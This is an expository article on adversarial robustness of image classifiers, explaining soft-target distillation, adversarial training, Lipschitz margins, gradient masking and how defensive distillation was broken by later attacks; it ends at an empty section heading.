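# Training Against a Reference Network's Soft Outputs for Adversarial Robustness, Compared with Defensive Distillation

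## Smooth functions, soft targets and how a defence is tested

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters its input to cause a wrong one. Neural networks trained in the ordinary way have almost none. A network that classifies photographs with 95% accuracy can drop to 0% when an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount most people would not notice.

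Some proposed defences change the training target. The network being trained, called the student, learns to reproduce the full output of another network, called the reference network or teacher, rather than a single label such as "cat". For a picture of a cat, the teacher's output might be 95% cat, 5% dog and almost nothing for truck. The hope is that the student will learn a smoother function, one whose output changes only a little when the input changes a little. A good test score does not show that this has happened, because training can also make a network harder to attack without making it more robust, as it did in many published defences.

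### Logits, temperature and distillation

A classifier takes an input $x$ and computes one score per class. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. For a picture of a cat, the logits might be 6 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck. At $T=1$ the probabilities are 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002. At $T=5$ they are 0.541, 0.297 and 0.163. A higher temperature raises the small probabilities relative to the largest but doesn't change the ranking, so the predicted class stays the same.

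Ordinary training uses a one-hot label, a vector with 1 for the right class and 0 everywhere else. The usual loss is the cross-entropy between a target $t$ and the output $p$, $H(t,p) = -\sum_i t_i \log p_i$. With a one-hot label, this reduces to minus the logarithm of the right class's probability, here $-\ln 0.950 = 0.051$. When the target is a full vector of probabilities (a soft target), the loss is often written as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,p) = \sum_i t_i \log (t_i/p_i)$. This equals the cross-entropy minus the target's entropy, and is zero only when the two vectors are equal. If the target is fixed, the two losses have the same gradient.

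Suppose a student assigns the same cat picture logits of 6, 0 and 3, swapping the teacher's values for dog and truck. Its cross-entropy against the label is still 0.051, since cat still gets 95%, but its KL divergence from the teacher's output is 0.135, so only training on the soft target penalises the swap.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, turned this into the standard recipe of knowledge distillation. They had no interest in attacks; they wanted a small network that performs like a large one, or like an average of several. One trains the large network first, runs it at a high temperature to get soft targets, and then trains the small network at the same temperature on a weighted sum:

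$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(T)}_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p^{(T)}_{\text{student}}\big) + (1-\lambda)\, H\big(y,\, p^{(1)}_{\text{student}}\big)$$

Here $y$ is the true label, and the soft term usually gets most of the weight. After training, the student runs at $T=1$. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the soft term's gradients, which shrink roughly as $1/T^2$. In the cat example, the divergence at $T=5$ is only 0.080, but multiplying it by 25 gives 2.0. As $T$ grows, the product tends to 3, which is the sum of the squared logit differences (9 + 9) divided by twice the number of classes. Hinton and colleagues showed more generally that, at high temperature and with logits centred on zero, distillation is the same as least-squares matching of the logits.

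On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, their large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. Training the smaller network to also match the large network's outputs at $T=20$ reduced its errors to 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set. After they raised its learned bias for the class "3", it missed only 14 threes. Presumably it had learned the shape of a 3 from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to other digits.

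Soft targets can carry much information about how the teacher generalises, but this does not show that they make the student robust. The loss constrains the student's outputs at the training inputs, and the student can match the targets there while its outputs still change steeply nearby. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) nevertheless proposed a version of this method, defensive distillation, as a protection against attack, but attacks defeated it in 2016.

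### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Given an input $x$ that the classifier labels correctly, an adversarial example is an input $x'$ with $\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon$ that it labels incorrectly. The radius $\varepsilon$ is meaningful only for a stated norm. The $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary length of the change, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The most common benchmark uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, which lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

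Real attackers have no reason to respect such a limit. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but they defend the setting because it is precise enough to test and because a network that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats.

The defence that has lasted is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem over the network's parameters $\theta$:

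$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximisation is an attack, which looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that maximises the loss $L$. The outer minimisation trains the network on the perturbed images. In practice, one attacks the current network on each batch of images, then takes a training step on the perturbed batch. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. However, Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around single images and kept reaching nearly the same loss, which is decent evidence, though not proof, that the attack gets close to the maximum.

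Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% under the strongest attack they ran. Undefended networks score far lower under attack. In 2020, RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, listed an ordinarily trained network at 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% under attack at a radius of 8/255. Even a weak single-step attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' undefended MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%, though at the much larger radius of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

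The output of a reference network, or teacher, can replace the label $y$ in the min-max formula. This leaves open which teacher to use and whether the student should match it on clean inputs, perturbed inputs or both.

### Smoothness, and why it needs a margin

The local Lipschitz constant is a precise measure of smoothness. For a function $f$ and a neighbourhood of $x$, it is the smallest number $L$ such that $\|f(a)-f(b)\| \le L\,\|a-b\|$ for all $a$ and $b$ in that neighbourhood. This is the largest ratio of output change to input change within the neighbourhood.

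To connect this with robustness, let $c$ be the predicted class at $x$ and define the margin function

$$g(u) = z_c(u) - \max_{j\neq c} z_j(u).$$

At $x$ itself this is the gap between the top two logits; write $g(x)=m$. The prediction can change only where $g$ falls to zero or below. If $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ in the neighbourhood, then for every perturbation $\delta$ that stays inside it

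$$g(x+\delta) \;\ge\; g(x) - L\,\|\delta\| \;=\; m - L\,\|\delta\|,$$

and the right-hand side is positive whenever $\|\delta\| < m/L$. No perturbation smaller than $m/L$ changes the class. (The neighbourhood has to reach that far. If it ends earlier, so does the guarantee.)

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) proves a version for the $\ell_2$ norm in which $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the whole logit vector. The guaranteed radius is then $m/(\sqrt2\,L)$, because the difference between two logits can change up to $\sqrt2$ times as fast as the vector does. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) applies the same idea with a local constant, which usually gives a much larger radius because a global constant has to cover the steepest point anywhere in the input space.

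In the cat example, $m=3$. A guarantee at the $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255 requires $L$ below $3 \div (8/255)$, or about 96 logits per unit of pixel change. With $L=60$, the prediction is safe. With $L=120$, it may still be safe, because a function can be steep without crossing zero, but the bound no longer guarantees it. Estimating $L$ from the steepest slope among sampled nearby points can underestimate it but not overestimate it, so the resulting radius may be too large. A guarantee needs an upper bound on $L$, which is harder to compute.

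The ratio also shows why smoothness is not useful by itself. A classifier that returns the same logits for every image is as smooth as possible, with $L=0$, but it is useless. A method that halves both $L$ and $m$ also gains nothing, because the ratio stays the same. Soft targets can easily have this effect. If a student learns at $T=1$ to match the flattened probabilities 0.541, 0.297 and 0.163, its logit margin will be $\ln(0.541/0.297)$, or 0.6, compared with the teacher's 3. Its Lipschitz constant then has to be one fifth of the teacher's just to keep the ratio the same. Robustness depends on the input margin, which is the distance an input can move before the prediction changes. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) distinguishes this from the class margin, which is $m$.

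The most treacherous case is plain rescaling. Multiply all logits by a constant $\alpha > 0$. The margin becomes $\alpha m$, the Lipschitz constant becomes $\alpha L$, and $m/L$ stays where it was. Every prediction on every input is the same as before, so every adversarial example is still there. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the input, on the other hand, changes drastically:

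$$\nabla_x H(y,p) = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\ne y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

With $\alpha = 100$ the logits for the cat are 600, 300 and 0. The probability of dog is about $10^{-130}$, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero, so $p_y$ becomes exactly 1 and the whole gradient vanishes. An attack that relies on this gradient then has no direction to move in. Dividing the logits by a large constant instead makes the probabilities nearly uniform and their slopes tiny. Neither change moves a decision boundary, so small softmax gradients or a flat-looking loss surface do not prove that a network is robust.

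This happens with real networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues with 81.30% clean accuracy. An attack on the cross-entropy left it at 79.67%, which looks like near-immunity. A broader set of attacks left 40.22%. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make the cross-entropy attack work far better. (Atzmon and colleagues had not been fooled; they had reported 43.17% themselves.)

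### The attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the cheapest attack in common use. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once and moves every pixel by the full radius in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

FGSM works well where the loss is close to linear and badly elsewhere. Networks trained only on FGSM examples at large radii can learn to resist those examples, but Mądry and colleagues found that such networks had no robustness to multi-step attacks.

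Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same sort. It normally starts from a random point in the allowed region and projects the result back into that region after each step. A typical CIFAR-10 setting is 20 steps of size 2/255 at radius 8/255. The person running the test chooses the step size, the number of steps and the loss to maximise, and the results depend on all three.

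Margin-based losses avoid the vanishing gradient by leaving out the softmax. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss is $\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$, the margin with its sign reversed, and an attack succeeds when this is positive. The CW loss still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein divide it by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits to get the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For the cat, the DLR is $-3/6 = -0.5$, and multiplying all the logits by a positive constant doesn't change it.

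In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples against a substitute network and tries them on the defended one, without using the defended network's gradients. This often works because different networks tend to make the same mistakes, but the results depend heavily on the choice of substitute. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was 50.0% accurate under a direct seven-step PGD attack, 64.2% when the examples came from a second network trained in the same way, and 86.0% when they came from an undefended one. Because the last figure is barely below the network's clean accuracy, testing a defence only with examples transferred from undefended networks gives very little evidence that it works.

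AutoAttack, also by Croce and Hein, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to choose:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy that adjusts its own step size;
- the same algorithm on a targeted form of the DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class;
- Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients.

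An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under all four of AutoAttack's attacks. For 48 of 49 published deterministic defences, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded 10 percentage points.

An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence under test. It might use a different loss, replace a step that gradients do not flow through, or target whichever component the defence relies on. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes reading the defence's paper for reasons why it might still be vulnerable, then building an attack that exploits them. Carlini and colleagues consider testing against adaptive attacks the most important part of any paper that proposes a defence, and think tests against attacks that ignore the defence are of very limited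 use. The procedure cannot be automated, which is presumably why so many papers test no further than AutoAttack.

### Checks for gradient masking

A defence causes gradient masking when it leaves an attack without useful gradients while adversarial examples remain close by. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on gradient masking. The three researchers broke six of those completely and one in part, within the limits that each paper had set for itself. Several signs give masking away, and a reader can look for most of them in a paper's results:

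- The same attack code should bring a similar undefended network close to zero. If it does not, the attack is faulty and its failure against the defence means nothing.
- Iterative attacks should beat single-step ones. The network of Mądry and colleagues passes: 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, 45.8% under twenty.
- Doubling the number of steps should make no further difference. If accuracy is still falling, the attack has not converged.
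- A larger radius should always give the attacker more successes, and a very large one should give total failure of the defence. At an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so nothing better than guessing is possible. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7.
- Attacks with access to gradients should beat attacks without it, including transfer attacks. In the results of Croce and Hein, a 2020 defence by Xiao and colleagues kept 32.34% accuracy against the better of the two PGD variants and only 20.44% against Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The original paper had claimed 52.4%.
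- Random sampling within the radius, with 100,000 points or more per image, should not find adversarial examples that the gradient attacks missed.

Failing a check is strong evidence that an evaluation is flawed, but passing every check is much weaker evidence that it is sound. Carlini and colleagues warn that completely ineffective defences could satisfy their whole checklist. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* cautions that a flawed evaluation does not show that the underlying technique is worthless, since another version of it might still improve robustness.

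### How high robust accuracy goes

On 2 April 2026, a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranked first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists it first. The second-placed entry, MeanSparse, adds an operation to a network of the same family after training. It has a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%, but an attack that works around the added operation lowers its robust accuracy to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks it by the lower number. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names MeanSparse the most robust model based on the uncorrected 75.28%.

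Bartoldson and colleagues set the record with a very large network and 300 million additional synthetic images, so it is not a fair standard for most experiments. The 98 robust CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel collected from the leaderboard have a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%, and their clean accuracy is on average 7.6 points below that of ordinarily trained networks with the same or a closely related architecture. The original method of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% under AutoAttack on RobustBench. If a small network without extra training data scores far above 60% in this setting, the most likely explanation is a weak attack.

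## Defensive distillation and why it failed

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, by Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and three colleagues, proposed training a classifier on another network's probabilities to make the classifier harder to fool. The method was attractive partly because it needed no new architecture, no adversarial examples and no extra computation once the network was in use. For some months it also seemed to work extremely well.

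### The procedure

The recipe is close to that of Hinton and colleagues, except that the student has the same architecture as the teacher, since the aim is robustness and not compression:

1. Train a network $F$ on the labelled training images with the softmax at a high temperature $T$, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run $F$ on the same images at the same temperature and record its probability vector for each one.
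3. Train a second network $F^d$ at temperature $T$, with these vectors as its only targets.
4. Deploy $F^d$ at $T=1$.

In step 3 the student minimises the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities and its own, averaged over the training set $\mathcal{X}$:

$$-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\sum_i F_i(x)\,\log F^d_i(x)$$

Every $x$ in this sum is an unmodified training image. Neither network sees a perturbed input at any stage.

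Papernot and colleagues expected the soft targets to help with images that resemble more than one class. For a badly written 7, the teacher might assign 60% to "7" and 40% to "1". A one-hot label would push the student to be certain that the image is a 7, whereas the soft target teaches it that the image resembles both digits. They hoped this would keep the student from fitting individual images too closely, so that it would respond more sensibly to similar inputs.

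The loss is lowest when the student's output equals the teacher's. "Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" acknowledges that an ideal training run would therefore end with a copy of the teacher. But the teacher is an ordinary network with no particular robustness, and a copy would have all of its adversarial examples. The student can be more robust only if it differs from the teacher, and the loss gives no reason to expect those differences to help.

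### The smoothness argument

Their other argument concerns the softmax itself. The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs. For the probabilities at temperature $T$, its entries are

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{p_i}{T}\Big(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_l p_l\,\frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x_j}\Big).$$

Papernot and colleagues concluded that, for fixed logits, raising the temperature shrinks every entry of the Jacobian, both through the factor $1/T$ and by flattening the exponentials. They wanted a small Jacobian because it means a smooth function.

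This is right at high temperatures, where the probabilities are nearly uniform and the entries fall in proportion to $1/T$, but not in general. In the cat picture with logits 6, 3 and 0, a pixel that raises only the cat logit, by one for each unit of pixel change, raises the probability of cat, $p$, at a rate of $p(1-p)/T$. This rate is 0.047 at $T=1$, 0.050 at $T=5$ and 0.002 at $T=100$. Raising $T$ from 1 to 5 makes the function slightly steeper because it moves the softmax out of a flat region.

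A bigger gap in the argument is that step 4 sets $T$ back to 1 for the deployed network, which removes the factor $1/T$. Papernot and colleagues' intuition was that training has already encoded the low sensitivity in the weights, and that changing the temperature afterwards does not change the weights. They said that this point needed further formal analysis.

### The reported results

"Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" tests nine-layer convolutional networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It attacks them with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels by a large amount. JSMA uses the network's derivatives to rank pixels by how much changing them would push the prediction toward a chosen wrong class. It sets the best pair of pixels to an extreme value and repeats until the network predicts that class or more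 than 112 values have changed. The paper uses 100 test images from each dataset and tries to turn each image into each of the nine wrong classes, for 900 attempts per network.

| Distillation temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| no distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 40 | 0.45% | 9.34% |
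| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Defensive distillation had little effect on accuracy. At $T=20$, the MNIST network's accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.05%, and the CIFAR-10 network's rose from 80.95% to 81.39%.

The original evaluation used only JSMA. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) added FGSM, with a radius of 0.3 on MNIST. Over the 10,000 test images, the attack's success rate fell from 88.03% on the ordinary network to less than 1.5% on the network distilled at $T=100$.

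In hindsight, several of the original measurements suggest that distillation made the gradients too small for the attack to use. Papernot and colleagues measured the average size of these gradients for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The number of images with an average below $10^{-40}$ rose from 8 without distillation to 7,908 at $T=100$. The experiments used 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about $10^{-38}$ and cannot represent positive numbers much smaller than $10^{-45}$. For about four fifths of the test set, the attack was therefore working with gradients that were zero or very close to it. Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation shrank gradients by a factor of up to $10^{30}$, and interpreted the same data as evidence of a smoother function.

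Average confidence on the CIFAR-10 test set also rose, from 71.85% at $T=1$ to 81.06% at $T=20$. This is the average probability of the predicted class, with wrong predictions counted as zero, so it cannot exceed the accuracy, which was 81.39% at $T=20$. When the distilled network was right, it therefore gave the correct class an average probability of 99.6%, which is odd for a network whose training was supposed to discourage overconfidence.

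They also estimated robustness directly, as the average share of input values that the attacker has to change. On MNIST it rose from 1.55% to 13.79% at $T=20$. But they measured it with JSMA, which stops after changing 112 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels, or 14.3%. An average so close to the limit suggests that most attempts reached it. Such an estimate gives the distance at which one attack succeeds, and is a poor guide to the distance of the nearest adversarial example if the attack is failing for a reason other than the model's robustness.

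In their 2015 paper, Papernot and colleagues thought defensive distillation would not start an arms race, because they did not see how an attacker could exploit knowing that the defender had used it.

### What happens to the logits

*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed how to exploit a weakness in defensive distillation. The smoothness argument assumes that the logits stay fixed as the temperature rises, but training can change them. The loss depends on the logits only through $z/T$, so a network training at temperature $T$ can reach the same probabilities and loss as an ordinary network by making its logits $T$ times larger. Cross-entropy training pushes the logits in that direction. When step 4 then sets the temperature to 1, the logits stay large but are no longer divided by $T$.

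On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the absolute values of the logits averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at $T=100$, an 83-fold increase. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, found roughly 15-fold growth at $T=30$ on a two-class version of MNIST. The logits do not seem to grow enough to offset the temperature fully, but they grow enough to saturate the softmax.

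Suppose an ordinary two-class network at $T=1$ gives the right class a probability of 99% and the other class 1%. This requires a logit gap of $\ln 99$, or about 4.6. A network at $T=100$ needs a gap of $100 \ln 99$, or about 460, to give the same probabilities. If this second network is then deployed at $T=1$, it gives the other class a probability of about $e^{-460}$, or $10^{-200}$. Single-precision arithmetic stores this as zero, so the gradient of the cross-entropy vanishes.

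None of this makes the network harder to fool, because multiplying every logit by 100 leaves $m/L$ unchanged. If the ordinary network has a margin of 4.6 logits and its margin function has a local Lipschitz constant of 100 logits per unit of pixel change, its guaranteed radius is $4.6/100$, or 0.046. Both quantities are 100 times larger for the distilled network, so its radius is $460/10{,}000$, also 0.046. The figure of $10^{30}$ is also less impressive than it sounds, because a saturated softmax has slopes that shrink exponentially with the logit gap, and widening the gap by 69 is enough to divide them by $10^{30}$.

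An attacker who knows this can divide the logits by $T$ before applying the softmax. In the example, this returns the probabilities to 99% and 1% and restores the gradient.

### The first break

Carlini and Wagner applied this to JSMA, which came in two versions that failed for different reasons. The published version differentiates the logits. Papernot and colleagues instead differentiated the softmax output in their distillation experiments, as they told Carlini and Wagner privately. That version fails because the softmax is saturated.

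The logit version of JSMA avoids vanishing gradients, but it gives equal weight to every change in a logit. A pixel might raise the target class by 10 and also raise a very unlikely class from −100 to −85. JSMA rejects this pixel even though the second change doesn't affect the prediction, because it accepts only pixels that lower the sum of the other classes' logits. This weakness exists on any network, and Carlini and Wagner found it a little surprising that JSMA works as well as it does on ordinary ones. Logits a hundred times larger make the irrelevant changes a hundred times larger too.

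A modified version of the JSMA attack divided the logits by $T$ before taking the softmax. It also replaced JSMA's scoring rule, a product of two terms, with a difference, and searched over single pixels instead of pairs. Against a network distilled at $T=100$, the original attack had succeeded only 0.45% of the time, but the modified attack reached its chosen wrong class for 96.4% of images, changing 36.4 pixels on average. It also worked at the other temperatures between 1 and 100. On an ordinary network, the modified attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average.

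Taken literally, those numbers mean the distilled network is easier to attack. Carlini and Wagner didn't claim this, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks. They claimed only that distillation gives no more protection than ordinary training, and the comparison is good enough to support that. The attack nearly always succeeds while changing under 5% of an image's pixels, so the defence can have done very little.

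### The second break

A repaired JSMA is still a greedy attack with no claim to find the smallest perturbation. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, therefore built new attacks that search for it. Given a target class $t$, they minimise

$$\|\delta\| + c\cdot \max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} z_i(x+\delta) - z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

over the perturbation $\delta$. The first term keeps the change small. The second is a targeted form of the CW loss, and it falls until the target's logit leads all others by $\kappa$, which is normally zero. A search over $c$ finds a good balance between the two. Because the objective uses logits, a saturated softmax has no effect on it, and if all the logits are a hundred times larger, a smaller $c$ makes up for it. The cross-entropy did worst among the seven objectives that Carlini and Wagner compared, and that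 was on ordinary networks.

They made one version for each of three norms: $\ell_2$, $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_0$, the number of changed pixels. All three succeeded on every image, with and without distillation. What can still differ is how far the attack has to move the image. These are the average distances for a randomly chosen target class, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and distillation at $T=100$:

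| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| $\ell_2$ | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that defensive distillation adds almost no value. That is fair for MNIST but somewhat harsh for CIFAR-10, where two of the three distances grew by about 80%. Some of the increase could be a real effect of the training, or the attack could be slightly less efficient on the distilled network; the experiment does not distinguish between the two. The increase hardly matters in absolute terms, because the average $\ell_\infty$ distance is still only 0.023, so the typical attack succeeds well within the usual benchmark radius of 8/255, or 0.031.

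Next they repeated the temperature experiment, training MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate dropped quickly as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. With the new $\ell_2$ attack, the correlation between temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example was −0.05. This is probably the clearest single result against the method, because temperature controls how often JSMA fails but has no visible relation to how far away the adversarial examples are.

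A later experiment, in Mandal and Guo's *Improving Defensive Distillation using Teacher Assistant* (2023), gave a conflicting result. They put one or more extra networks between teacher and student, and ran Carlini and Wagner's attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at temperatures from 1 to 40. They report that the average distance to an adversarial example generally grew with the temperature, and grew further with the extra networks. They cut the $\ell_0$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks to 1,000 iterations, and a weaker attack overestimates this distance. The $\ell_2$ attack kept its 10,000 iterations, so that result is harder to dismiss. Still, they describe the gain from repeated distillation as not huge and concede that distillation mostly cannot provide a substantial defence against modern attacks, so the disagreement is at most over whether the benefit is zero or small.

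### Transfer from an ordinary network

Gradient masking protects a network only from attackers who need its gradients, so a transfer attack is a natural way to expose it. For their transfer attack, Carlini and Wagner raised the parameter $\kappa$, which makes the attack push each example past the decision boundary until the wrong class leads by a wide margin. Such examples are more likely to fool another network too.

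They first tried this between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data. The share of examples that transferred rose with $\kappa$ and reached nearly 100% at about $\kappa=20$. When the second network was distilled at $T=100$, the share reached 100% only at $\kappa=40$. The distilled network was therefore somewhat harder to fool, which fits the slightly larger distances in the direct attack, but it still failed completely against an attacker who did not use its gradients. JSMA with full access to such a network had succeeded less than 1% of the time, and a direct attack that does far worse than a transfer attack is a standard sign of masking.

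Papernot and McDaniel helped develop a black-box attack that also defeated distilled networks. The attack trains an undefended substitute to mimic the defended network, then uses FGSM examples generated on the substitute against the defended network. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) gives gradient masking as the accepted explanation, meaning that distillation makes the gradient harder to obtain without removing the weakness. Katzir and Elovici explain more precisely that distillation at a high temperature makes the network more confident in its existing predictions. This removes the gradient on correctly classified images, but it also makes the network more confident in the wrong answer once an image has crossed the decision boundary.

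### Why a targeted attack needs no repair

An attacker who targets a particular wrong class does not need to rescale the logits. Katzir and Elovici found that targeted FGSM, a one-step attack that predates Carlini and Wagner's, bypasses defensive distillation without modification. It works because the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to a logit is $p_i - t_i$, where $t$ is the label vector used in the loss.

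An untargeted attack uses the true label and tries to raise the loss. On a distilled network, the true class has $p_i = t_i = 1$ and every other class has $p_i = t_i = 0$, so the derivatives $p_i - t_i$ all vanish. A targeted attack uses the target class as the label and tries to lower the loss. The derivative is then $0 - 1 = -1$ for the target class and $1 - 0 = 1$ for the true class. These are the largest magnitudes possible, and they occur because the network is saturated. The gradient with respect to the pixels is $\nabla_x z_{\text{true}} - \nabla_x z_{\text{target}}$, and the attack steps against it, which lowers the true class's logit and raises the target's.

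Logit scaling explains most of the data, but not all of it. If vanishing gradients were the whole explanation, dividing the logits by $T$ should also repair untargeted FGSM. Carlini and Wagner report that it doesn't, and that they are unable to explain why. Katzir and Elovici don't settle the question, since they analyze the network as deployed, without rescaling. The anomaly is little evidence of robustness, because a single step of fixed length can miss adversarial examples for many reasons, and stronger attacks find them on every image.

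Two of Katzir and Elovici's broader conclusions go too far. They call defensive distillation completely effective against untargeted attacks, but this holds only for attacks that follow the cross-entropy gradient of the true class, and any successful targeted attack also achieves an untargeted attacker's goal. They also argue that blocking targeted attacks would make a network unable to learn, because those attacks rely on the same gradients as training. That argument assumes that a defence has to remove gradients, but adversarial training leaves them in place and tries to move the decision boundary further from the images.

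### The reply

Papernot and McDaniel accepted both criticisms in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017). They wrote that the original method works by gradient masking, and that both optimisation attacks, such as Carlini and Wagner's, and black-box transfer attacks defeat it. Their revised version still trains a second network on labels that depend on the first, but changes nearly everything else.

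The temperature stays at 1 throughout. The first network trains on the ordinary labels. It then processes each training image $N$ times with dropout switched on, which means that a random subset of its units is inactive on each pass. If the logits vary a lot between passes, the network is uncertain about the image. Papernot and McDaniel measure this by the variance $\sigma(x)$ and give the second network an additional output, an outlier class for inputs that it should refuse to classify. The new label for $x$ divides the probability between that class and the correct one:

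$$k_{\text{correct}}(x) = 1 - \alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\max_{x'} \sigma(x')}, \qquad k_{\text{outlier}}(x) = \alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\max_{x'} \sigma(x')}$$

All other classes get zero. The training loss also includes a term on the gap between the correct class's logit and the largest wrong one, added to deal with very small perturbations.

On MNIST, with $N=20$ and $\alpha=0.9$, the second network reached 97.28% accuracy, compared with 98.41% for an ordinary network, and classified fewer than 1% of clean images as outliers. A larger $\alpha$ caught more adversarial examples, but from 1.0 upwards it also rejected more clean images. Papernot and McDaniel tested the second network against a one-step gradient attack, JSMA and an optimisation attack in the style of Carlini and Wagner. These attacks fooled an undefended network 90.8%, 92.2% and 96.0% of the time, respectively. Against the first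 two, the second network recovered the right class or flagged the input as an outlier in a large fraction of cases, as long as the $\ell_2$ size of the perturbation stayed below 4. The optimisation attack still succeeded in a range of settings.

Papernot and McDaniel also checked for masking. They transferred attacks from substitutes with the same architecture and training data, some undefended and some with the new defence, and found error rates comparable to those of direct attacks. With the original method, the two rates had differed widely, so this is progress on masking. The evidence for robustness is weaker. They call the evaluation preliminary, they tested only on MNIST, and nobody outside their group appears to have published an attempt to break the revised version, so its robustness is best regarded as unknown.

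The revision also removed the information about similarity between classes that had made the method a distillation. The original method was meant to give a 7 that looks like a 1 a label with some probability on 1. The new labels assign zero to every wrong digit, so the second network learns only how uncertain the first network was.

### What the failure rules out

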